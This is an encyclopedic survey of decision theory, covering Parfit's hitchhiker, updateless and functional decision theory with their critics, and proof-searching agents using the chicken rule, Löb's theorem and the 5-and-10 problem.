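### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit used the case to examine the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational for anyone to do what they believe will be worse for them. The case shows that people who never act against their own interest can do worse than people who sometimes do. Parfit denied that this refutes the theory, because the theory doesn't require anyone to have the harmful disposition. Under the theory, the traveller should become trustworthy if he can. Paying is then still irrational, but it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" and did not conclude that the traveller ought to pay.

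Parfit used two stories to argue that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In the first, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if he opens it. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, though what he does under its influence is irrational. In the second, two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which makes the other his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes it rational to do so. One day the bomber forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The other refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit held that the refusal was irrational, even though it had been rational to become disposed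 to refuse. He therefore rejected the inference from "it is rational to make yourself believe that this act is rational" to "this act is rational". He allowed that there might be other grounds for keeping a costly promise.

David Gauthier accepted an inference of the kind that Parfit rejected. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if keeping agreements is the most advantageous disposition for an agent whom others can read, then acting on that disposition is also rational, even when it requires a sacrifice at the time. The coconut story doesn't refute him, because a defender can say that the refusal was part of the best available plan and turned out badly, as a good bet can.

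### What precommitment cannot reach

While still in the desert, causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to pay later if they could. One possible fix is therefore to keep either theory and add a habit of making commitments early. This takes resources and foresight, and Soares and Fallenstein also found a problem that commitments can't solve for a causal agent.

In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher from the evidential blackmail case again predicts the trading program's behavior from its source code. She has a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost her and the program at least $150 million each unless the program sends her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees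 this and releases the virus, which she would not have done to a program that refuses to pay. A causal agent that sees the danger before she copies its code will rewrite itself to refuse, because doing so causes her to predict a refusal.

Retro blackmail changes only the timing. The researcher already has a copy of the program's original code, and the program gets a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows about this chance and includes it in her prediction. The causal agent reasons that the researcher's decision depends on what the copy would do, which nothing the agent does now can affect. If the copy would rewrite itself to refuse, she won't release the virus, and the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. If the copy wouldn't, she will release it, and an agent that has rewritten itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million.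 So the agent leaves its code alone. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher releases the virus. A causal agent that is certain of the threat would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

More generally, a causal agent that can edit itself will protect itself against predictions based on its edited code, but it stays vulnerable to anyone who holds an earlier copy. Soares and Fallenstein add that evidential agents are unstable in a similar way, so we can't expect either kind of agent to repair its own decision theory.

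### Choosing before updating

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An agent can compare policies by their expected results before it observes anything, then take the action that the best policy assigns to what it observes, instead of updating on the observation and then comparing actions. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the expected loss is $10,990 under the policy of paying and $990,000 under the policy of not paying, so the agent pays.

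Wei Dai (2009) proposed the best-known version in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and people soon called it updateless decision theory (UDT). He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has preferences about how certain programs run, some of which call S, and it picks the output for which it expects them to run best. A conflict with X never leads it to set a program's probability to zero.

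Dai writes his main example, counterfactual mugging, as a short program. The agent starts with $100, and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, a predictor named Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega adds $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega is always right, an agent that pays ends up with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always ends up with $100. An agent that updates on heads refuses because it sees only a request for $100, but Dai's agent pays.

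The agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the agent scores points for accurate predictions. Its best output after each draw is the share of red among the remaining balls, the same answer ordinary updating gives.

In 2009, Dai's algorithm still chose an output for the current input alone. A follow-up post in 2010 made it choose the whole policy, which matters when several copies of an agent receive different inputs and have to coordinate. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the result as a formula:

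> EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest value and returns f(X).

Soares and Fallenstein trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Gauthier and to 2004 work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne on an infinite decision problem, and they mention a similar 2010 proposal by Christopher Meacham. They argue that policy selection can't do worse than updating, because "on each observation, do what an updating agent would do" is one of the policies. That is correct if we judge policies by the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. Someone who thinks that an agent in town should use the probabilities it has in town will not accept the comparison.

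An agent that chooses a policy still needs a way to work out what each policy would lead to. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the two matters separately. An agent may or may not update first, and it may evaluate its options evidentially, causally or functionally (explained below), which makes six theories. An updateless causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, where an updateless evidential agent cooperates. In the retro blackmail case, a policy-selecting causal agent still pays, because it treats the researcher's copy of it as independent of itself.

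### Supposing a different output

The remaining step is to treat the copy's behaviour as depending on the same decision. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky summed up his approach as choosing as if one controlled the output of an abstract computation. He and Soares later developed this into functional decision theory (FDT).

A functional agent sees itself as computing a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Other things can depend on the same function. Two working calculators both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguishes it from coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green wouldn't change the other's color.

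The formula resembles Pearl's version of CDT, with the intervention moved:

> CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
>
> FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility, x is the observation, P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. A causal agent sets its physical act, while a functional agent sets a node that stands for the output of its decision function on input x. Whatever depends on that output changes too, including the prediction. The agent uses the observation only to select which node to set, so it doesn't treat x's occurrence as fixed.

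In town, a functional agent considers what would follow if its function returned "refuse" on the input "I am in town". The driver would probably have foreseen the refusal and left the agent in the desert. The agent therefore pays, even though it knows it is already in town. This reasoning works even if the driver uses a different decision function. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, it is enough that the driver bases the prediction on the agent's function.

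The same rule gives the results Yudkowsky and Soares wanted in other problems. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the function. It smokes in the smoking lesion case because the lesion does not depend on the function. In retro blackmail, the researcher's copy of the agent computes the same function, so the agent expects that if it rewrites itself, the copy will too.

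FDT tells an agent to refuse blackmail only if a policy of refusing costs less on average than paying. In a version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, the policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. At 0.11%, the policy costs $1,100, so the agent pays.

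### Is it rational to pay once in town?

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he considers someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer, and who will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, this person should refuse, since people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can't avoid it by refusing. The same reasoning applies to the traveller in town. Being the kind of person who pays was useful for getting the ride, but the traveller has already had it.

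Schwarz also doubts that functional agents do better. If we compare agents who face the same choice, with the virus released or the million in plain view, the causal agent does better. Functional agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime to consider this, but he doesn't think it determines which act is rational.

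A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the cases in which the functional agent does worse can't occur if the predictor is perfect, and are rare if it is merely good. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He prefers to test a theory on many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this test is better. Other defenders suggest that the person holding the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning, where a refusal still prevents the threat. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

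Schwarz's own counterexample involves a man deciding whether to have children. Children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them, and he has a worse life than a causal agent would. The reader objected that this needs an endless line of such fathers, because the earliest one would have had no reason to have children. The objection holds if every father certainly faced the same choice, but Schwarz's version needs only a significant chance that this man's father did.

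William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a stark example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, which you can see, and the right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right box. Otherwise, it would have left the left box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict you again. Under CDT and EDT, you should take the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left one and burn to death, because if your decision function returned "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

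This principle also forbids paying the driver, because the traveller in town is certain of the situation and does better by keeping the $1,000. So the bomb case is a problem for anyone who thinks paying is obviously rational, since the two cases seem to differ mainly in how much the agent gives up and how rarely the predictor fails. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies that the critics forget the dependence between agent and predictor that these problems assume. But MacAskill states the dependence openly and denies that it matters to someone who can see the bomb.

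Schwarz gets cooperative behaviour another way, by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride will refuse a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. Likewise, a causal agent that would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise will pay the driver. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self, which its author regards as outside decision theory. This makes the recommendations somewhat less strange, but it gives up the claim that instrumental rationality requires paying.

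### Supposing the impossible

FDT has a gap that its inventors, Yudkowsky and Soares, acknowledge. If an agent's function returns "pay", a different output from the same function would violate arithmetic. The agent can therefore evaluate refusal only by supposing a mathematical falsehood and working out what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that revises the agent's probabilities on the supposition that a given logical sentence is true, but they don't know how to define one. They instead assume that someone supplies a correct graph G, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In its defence, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

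Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose something possible, such as that it is the kind of agent that refuses. This would work for the driver, who reads this particular traveller's face, but not for a distant twin that runs the original function. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related variant, in which the agent supposes that it used a different decision function. They found that the agent would also have to suppose that everyone predicting its actual function does so as if that function behaved like the new one, which brings back the original difficulty.

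Schwarz adds that it is unclear whether an agent that supposes a different output for one decision problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. A worse difficulty comes from proofs by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If a functional agent reasons this way, everything follows from the supposition that its function returns "refuse". It would be in the desert, and it would also be in town with a million dollars. Schwarz mentions in passing that mathematical truth and provability are not quite the same, but says that the difference won't help. Slepnev's agent relies on this difference, since it can get sensible results from a false supposition as long as it can't prove that the supposition is false.

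## Proof-searching agents and the chicken rule, 2010 to 2014

Slepnev first tried his length-limited agent on Newcomb's problem. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, he wrote the problem as a program that calls the agent once for the prediction and once for the choice. Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both.

```
U():
    transparent = 1,000
    if A() = 2, opaque = 0; otherwise opaque = 1,000,000
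    if A() = 2, return opaque + transparent; otherwise return opaque
```

Two theorems follow from this code, however A() is implemented: "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov called such a pair a moral argument for action 1, because proving both theorems gives an agent a reason to take that action.

If the length limit leaves room for these theorems and a few more lines, the same argument as for the two bills shows that the search finds no other values, so the agent takes one box. A reader of Slepnev's post wondered why the agent couldn't follow this argument itself, conclude that it won't take both boxes, and so run into a contradiction. The agent can't do this because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA doesn't prove.

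The agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent without assigning any probabilities, so it never has to divide by zero. But the choice depends on the length limit, and in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev complained that this limit is a "magic constant" that no one can derive from the universe program. Without the limit, an agent that searches until it has some value for each action may find a spurious proof first, act on it, and thereby make its conclusion true.

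### The spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem

The standard example is the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, with the universe program from before, which returns whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant use an agent that takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better:

```
A():
    search for a proof of
        "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)"
        with x and y among 0, 5 and 10
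    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

It seems that the search should fail, since five dollars is not better than ten. But if the search is long enough, it succeeds. Let P be this sentence:

> **P:** (A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)

Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. A()=5 → U()=5, from the code of U().
2. □P → A()=5, from the code of A(). P has x = 5 and y = 0, so if there is a proof of P, the agent finds a proof with x > y and returns 5.
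3. A()=5 → A()≠10, because a program returns only one value.
4. A()≠10 → (A()=10 → U()=0), because a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
5. □P → (A()=10 → U()=0), from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, from lines 1 and 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the five. The statement PA proves is true. Its first half is true because the agent returns 5 and the universe pays 5, and its second half is true because A() is not 10. The mistake is in the agent's program, which uses P to compare the two bills even though the second half of P gives no information about what the ten-dollar bill is worth.

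A causal agent in the same position takes the ten. It calculates the payoff of setting its action to each option, so knowing what it will do makes no difference. An evidential agent that is certain of taking the five cannot assign a value to taking the ten, whereas the proof-based agent assigns it a definite but wrong value.

Line 2 depends on the length limit. □P means that P has a proof of any length, but the agent finds only proofs within its limit. For a real program, □P therefore has to mean "P has a proof short enough for the search", and the whole derivation has to fit within the limit too. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. An agent with a low enough limit doesn't find the proof and takes the ten by default, so in this problem a longer search makes the agent worse off.

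Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent needs a proof to take the five but not to take the ten. Slepnev's agent treats the actions alike, so the order in which it finds proofs matters. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives the spurious proof for an agent of this sort and marks the two steps that infer "the agent finds this proof" from "there is a proof". These steps require the agent to know, for example, that it would find a proof of "A()=10 → U()=0" before any proof that gives the ten a higher value. If the agent could always take these steps, it could also prove, in the same way, that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

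### Short proofs and bad proof searchers

One remedy is to look at short proofs first. This works in the 5-and-10 problem because the natural proofs, which use only the code of U(), take a few lines. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that when the universe becomes harder to predict, the natural proofs get much longer while the spurious ones don't.

Slepnev had described how this could happen in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credited Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten these agents. His agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by other means. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. Q searches for a proof of one particular sentence X, "action 1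 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5", and passes it to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem it then proves X, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

Every proof that Q returns is valid. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*, a commenter noted that Q differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring natural proofs. Slepnev was more worried that someone might build such a searcher by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the other action is better must then include the steps of that computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 can omit them. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs will then find the spurious proof. If the long computation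 ends in a payment of 0, the same searcher makes the agent choose correctly for a bad reason.

Forbidding the agent to use the line "A() is not 10" wouldn't help much, because the agent could reach the same fact through some other program or number that encodes its behaviour. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested subtler filters. One would reject "P implies Q" if the shortest way to prove it goes through "not P". Slepnev replied that he could defeat this filter by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee would depend on the details of the proof order. Another suggestion was to trust a conditional if its proof uses nothing about the agent's code. This is enough for Newcomb's problem as written above, but an agent that has to recognize a disguised copy of itself needs proofs about its own code.

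Another suggestion was to imagine a small chance that the agent has been replaced by a program that acts at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev accepted that this handles Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor's copy are always replaced together, but he thought that assumption too strong. He doubted that the method works if they are replaced independently. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent only 95% certain of facing the 5-and-10 problem can still reason through the spurious proof within that 95%.

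### The halting-oracle agent

These filters are all meant to separate good proofs from bad ones. The chicken rule instead stops PA from proving that the agent won't take an action. Nesov worked it out in April 2011 on a private decision theory mailing list, where he phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev proposed giving the agent a halting oracle, and Nesov saw that the chicken rule gave a much neater result with the oracle.

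A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports, in a single step, whether a given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of φ stops exactly when φ has a proof, so the oracle can also report whether φ is provable. An agent with the oracle therefore needs no limit on proof length. Slepnev explained in the discussion of *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* that removing this limit was the oracle's main purpose. No computer can contain such a device, but PA can still describe the agent, because each of the oracle's answers corresponds to a sentence of the form □φ.

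Let S be the formal theory the agent uses, for example PA. The agent does the following:

1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a. This is the chicken rule.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u from step 2.

The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Slepnev called step 1 "playing chicken with the universe" because if the agent's theory proves that it won't take some action, the agent takes that action and so makes the theory wrong.

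In the Newcomb program above, this agent takes one box. Slepnev proved it with two lemmas.

> **Lemma 1.** S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

Both follow from the code of U() without any examination of A().

> **Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

Suppose that S also proved A()=1 → U()=42. U() can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A()≠1. Step 1 would then make the agent return an action that S had proved it would not return, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument works for action 2.

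By the same reasoning, step 1 never takes effect if S is sound. In step 2 the agent finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. In step 3 it returns 1, so U() returns 1,000,000.

Slepnev's post originally said that returning a refuted action would make S *inconsistent*, and a reader corrected this to *unsound*. The difference matters when S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the earlier example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. Suppose the agent applies the chicken rule to action 1 first. S proves that every sentence has a proof, including A()≠1, so it also proves that the agent returns 1 at the first test and therefore doesn't return 2. But S doesn't actually prove A()≠1, because it is consistent and proves A()=1. The first test therefore fails, and at the second the agent finds the proof of A()≠2, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

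S can't prove Lemma 2, because it can't prove its own soundness. We can see from outside that the agent will take one box, but the agent's own theory can't establish this.

The rule also blocks the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem when the agent has an oracle and applies the rule to the ten first. If PA proved P, which contains A()=10 → U()=0, then A()≠10 would follow from this and the natural theorem A()=10 → U()=10. The agent would then immediately take the ten and receive 10, which would make P false. PA therefore proves □P → ¬P instead of □P → P, and Löb's theorem no longer gives a proof of P.

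Slepnev valued the result because it defines optimal decisions in a deterministic universe. If S proves that one action is best, this agent takes it. The definition doesn't cover universes in which step 2 fails. A reader suggested giving a utility of zero to any action without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal, because universes in which step 2 fails often come from games between players with different payoffs, for which he had no good solution.

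### The rule without an oracle

The oracle isn't essential. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compared the chicken rule to the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. That proof uses a program that runs the supposed decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. An agent can do the same to its own reasoning for a limited time. This is enough because the agent only needs to avoid predicting its action until it has acted.

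Suppose that the natural proofs have length at most L, and that the search takes N steps to check all proofs of that length. The agent first runs its search for M steps, where M is larger than N. If it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action. Suppose that one of the first N steps produced the spurious theorem A()=1 → U()=0. Together with the natural theorem for action 1, this gives a proof of A()≠1 only slightly longer than 2L. If M is large enough to cover proofs of that length, the agent will have found this proof and taken action 1, so its theory is unsound. A sound theory therefore produces no spurious theorem before the agent decides.

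The drawback is that someone has to know L. A reader objected that N and M are part of the agent's code, so raising them could make proofs about the agent longer and increase L too. Nesov agreed that this was possible and said that the method needs an upper bound on L that holds for the chosen M. Finding such a bound is easy in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs don't involve the agent's code.

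The idea that agents should not predict their own choices is older than these programs. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposed a principle that forbids circularity in choices, similar to the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid logical paradoxes. The principle affects what people may predict about their own choices. Nesov's agent doesn't need such a prohibition, because its reaction to any such prediction guarantees that a sound theory won't prove one.

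Many people nevertheless found the rule unattractive. Benson-Tilsen objected that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he didn't know whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, which would avoid the undefined values of evidential decision theory. But Benson-Tilsen noted that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

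A commenter on Slepnev's post at first thought that the rule had solved an old problem, because it gives the agent a consistent account of the consequences of every action. The commenter was later less impressed, reasoning that replacing the agent everywhere in the world with an equivalent program opaque to S would have much the same effect. But anyone who can find all the places to make that replacement has already solved the hard part of the problem. This objection seems too harsh, since an agent that follows the rule doesn't have to find those places.

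### What happens when the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent could do without the chicken rule if it searched in a sensible order. His agent has a halting oracle and a fixed list of possible utilities for each action. For each action a, it goes down the list and stores the first u for which PA proves A()=a → U()=u. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility.

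Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the agent tests the value 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and the value 5 first for the five-dollar bill. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □(A()≠10). Then PA also proves A()=10 → U()=0, so the agent stores 0 for the ten.
2. The agent stores 5 for the five, because it tests that value first and A()=5 → U()=5 is a theorem.
3. The agent therefore takes the five, so A()≠10.
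4. This proves □(A()≠10) → A()≠10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves A()≠10.

So the agent takes the five. If it had tested the value 10 first for the ten-dollar bill, it would have stored 10 whether or not PA refuted that action, and would have taken the ten.

For each action, the general theorem uses the utility the action really yields and the utility the agent tests first. The agent always stores one of these two. If it finds a proof of any value other than the real one, PA proves two values for the action and hence proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every value for the action, and the agent stores the one it tests first.

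Benson-Tilsen defines action *b* as dominating action *c* if both of *b*'s numbers are higher than the utility the agent tests first for *c*. An action is safe if it dominates every action that actually yields more utility and is not dominated by any that actually yields less. He proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. The agent breaks ties by a fixed numbering of the actions. In the example, the five dominates the ten because 5 is higher than 0, so the five is safe.

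From this he concludes that playing chicken is the only way to win. Suppose the first value the agent tests for some action is below some possible outcome. Another action might actually pay that outcome and so dominate this one, and the agent would then never take this action, however much it paid. To be certain of the best result, the agent must therefore first test each action with a value at least as high as every possible outcome. A value above every possible outcome passes the test only if PA has refuted the action. The agent would then take a refuted action, which can't happen if PA is sound. Testing such a value first thus has the same effect as the chicken rule.

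The result is narrower than its slogan suggests, because it covers only agents that have a halting oracle, know their own search order and use only the stored values. It assumes that PA is sound, that the payoff depends only on the action, and that PA can prove each action's real payoff. It compares these agents only by search order, and it requires an order that works in *every* such universe, though many orders work in a particular one.

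The word "only" is strictly correct if there is no limit on what the neglected action might yield. If there are two actions and the possible outcomes are just 0, 5 and 10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem allows another order that never fails. The agent tests 10 first for one action and 5 first for the second, and prefers the second in a tie. Benson-Tilsen treats the result as small evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs must limit their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents who don't know them all.

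### Searching from the best outcome down

A simpler program builds the chicken rule into the order of search. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give it in this form, again with an oracle:

```
A():
    for each possible outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=o", return a
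    return the first action on the list
```

One example is the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first searches for a proof that some action yields 3. Getting 3 would require it to defect while its twin cooperates, but the two always act alike, so no such proof exists. The agent then searches for a proof that some action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates, whereas a causal agent would defect.

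This program has no explicit rule for refuted actions, but suppose that PA proved A()≠a for some action a. PA would then also prove that taking a leads to the best outcome, since a false antecedent implies anything. The search would therefore end in its first round, either with a or with another action that PA proves to be as good. It can't end with a, because then PA would have proved a falsehood. So either the agent takes an action that really leads to the best outcome, or PA refutes none of its actions and every proof the agent finds is natural.

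The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* presents the same mechanism as a danger, which it calls the heavy ghost problem. An agent knows that ten dollars is more than five and concludes that it will never take the five. "I take the five" is then false and so implies any utility, and the agent takes the five. Whether an agent makes this mistake depends, as the entry notes, on what it can deduce about itself. The agent that searches from the best outcome down can't prove "I will never take the five" unless it gets the best outcome. If PA proved this sentence in any other case, the agent would take the five and PA would be unsound.

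The agent's theory can still prove spurious conditionals when they do no harm. Suppose the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem and tests the ten before the five. It first checks whether PA proves A()=10 → U()=10. PA does, so the agent returns 10. PA can verify this short run, so it also proves A()≠5 and hence A()=5 → U()=10, which is useless as a description of what taking the five-dollar bill would yield. This conditional doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the agent has already stopped at the best outcome.

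If the agent tests the five first, it starts by checking whether PA proves A()=5 → U()=10. Since the five pays 5, this amounts to proving A()≠5. PA doesn't prove it, because the agent would then take the five. The agent then checks the ten and takes it. With this order, PA can't prove what the agent will do. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), also dropped the explicit chicken rule when he restated his agent in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*.

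This protection works only when the agent is evaluating itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same procedure to a different program, one that always returns Low. High yields 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA easily proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves that returning Medium would yield 3. If the procedure tests Medium before High, it selects Medium as the program's best action. When the agent evaluates itself, no proof that it won't take Medium exists, because such a proof would lead it to take Medium. The constant program lacks this protection because it returns Low regardless of what is proved about it.

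The procedure therefore lets an agent choose its own actions, but it doesn't tell us in general what would have happened if some program had acted differently. Slepnev had already warned in 2010 that his agent would fail badly if it reasoned about other agents in this way. Soares and Fallenstein found the failure troubling and doubted that the logical implications of A()=a are the right way to interpret an impossible supposition.

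### Parfit's hitchhiker by proof search

These agents have no input, so it isn't obvious how they should handle an observation. This matters in the hitchhiker problem. The following argument is derived from the definitions of the agent and the problem, and is not a published theorem. Assume that the driver predicts perfectly, and let A() return what the traveller would do on reaching town, "pay" or "refuse". This output is already a policy, since it settles in advance how the traveller responds to being in town.

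```
U():
    if A() = pay, town = yes; otherwise town = no
    if town = no, return −1,000,000
    if A() = pay, return −1,000; otherwise return 0
```

The first line represents the driver's decision. From this code PA proves

- A()=pay → U()=−1,000,
- A()=refuse → U()=−1,000,000.

The two lemmas for Newcomb's problem apply without change, so the halting-oracle agent finds only these values and pays. The agent that searches from the best outcome down also pays. The outcome 0 would require the traveller to refuse to pay in town, and PA doesn't prove that either action leads to it.

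Now suppose that the programmer wants the agent to use what it sees. When the traveller arrives, the agent adds "town = yes" to PA as an axiom and reasons in the enlarged theory. This theory proves:

1. town = yes, the new axiom.
2. town = yes → A()=pay, from the code of U().
3. A()=pay, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A()≠refuse, from line 3.
5. A()=refuse → U()=u, for every u, from line 4 by explosion.

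Line 4 triggers the chicken rule, so the halting-oracle agent refuses. The other agent also refuses, because it finds line 5 with u = 0, the best outcome on its list. If A() returns "refuse", the driver foresees it and leaves the traveller in the desert. The axiom "town = yes" is therefore false, so the enlarged theory is unsound and the guarantee against spurious proofs no longer applies.

An evidential agent that updates on being in town also refuses, but to save $1,000. The proof-based agent refuses because its theory proves that it won't, regardless of the money. Suppose that anyone who refuses in town is fined $5,000. Evidential and causal agents now pay the driver because paying is cheaper, and the driver can foresee this and rescue them. The halting-oracle agent with the extra axiom still proves A()≠refuse, so it still refuses and stays in the desert.

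In the discussion of *Controlling Constant Programs*, one reader asked whether the approach fails in the hitchhiker problem. Another replied that it doesn't, because the agent never updates on its evidence and so never uses that evidence in its proofs. A participant described the alternative to updating as making a single conditional choice unconditionally. Policy selection therefore does more for a proof-based agent than raise its average utility. It also keeps observations out of the agent's proofs, which matters because an observation can amount to a proof of the agent's own action if that action helps determine what it observes.

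### Models of PA as alternative worlds

The hitchhiker agent compares paying with refusing, although it does only one of them. It can be understood as comparing models of PA, which serve as alternative worlds. The theorems of PA are the sentences that hold in all its models, so PA proves A()=a → U()=u exactly when U() returns u in every model where A() returns a. An agent with an oracle can therefore value an action by what happens in all the worlds where it takes that action.

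In the standard model of PA, the agent takes its actual action, so it can take a different one only in nonstandard models. If an action occurred in no model, every statement about the models containing it would be vacuously true, as happens in a spurious proof. Under the chicken rule, PA doesn't refute any action, so each one occurs in at least one model.

Any model in which the halting-oracle agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem contains an element that satisfies the formula for "a proof that the agent won't take both boxes", although no such proof exists among the ordinary numbers. The theorems of Lemma 1 have real proofs, so the oracle reports them as provable in such a model too. If the chicken rule doesn't take effect in the model, no action has two provable values there, and the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. It can therefore take both boxes only through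 the chicken rule, which requires □(A()≠2) to hold in the model.

The agent that tests the five first in the 5-and-10 problem is an even simpler case. It takes the five if and only if PA proves that it doesn't. It has the same form as the earlier program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it does not return 1. The agent therefore takes the five in exactly those models in which □⊥ holds and PA appears to be inconsistent.

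Stalnaker and Lewis evaluated an action by the most similar world in which the agent takes it. A proof-based agent instead uses models that differ from our world in what appears to be provable. This does no harm in the problems above, because U() depends only on the action, so the five-dollar bill is worth 5 in every model in which the agent takes it. But if U() also depends on what PA proves, an action's payoff in all of these models can differ from what the agent would get if it really took that action.

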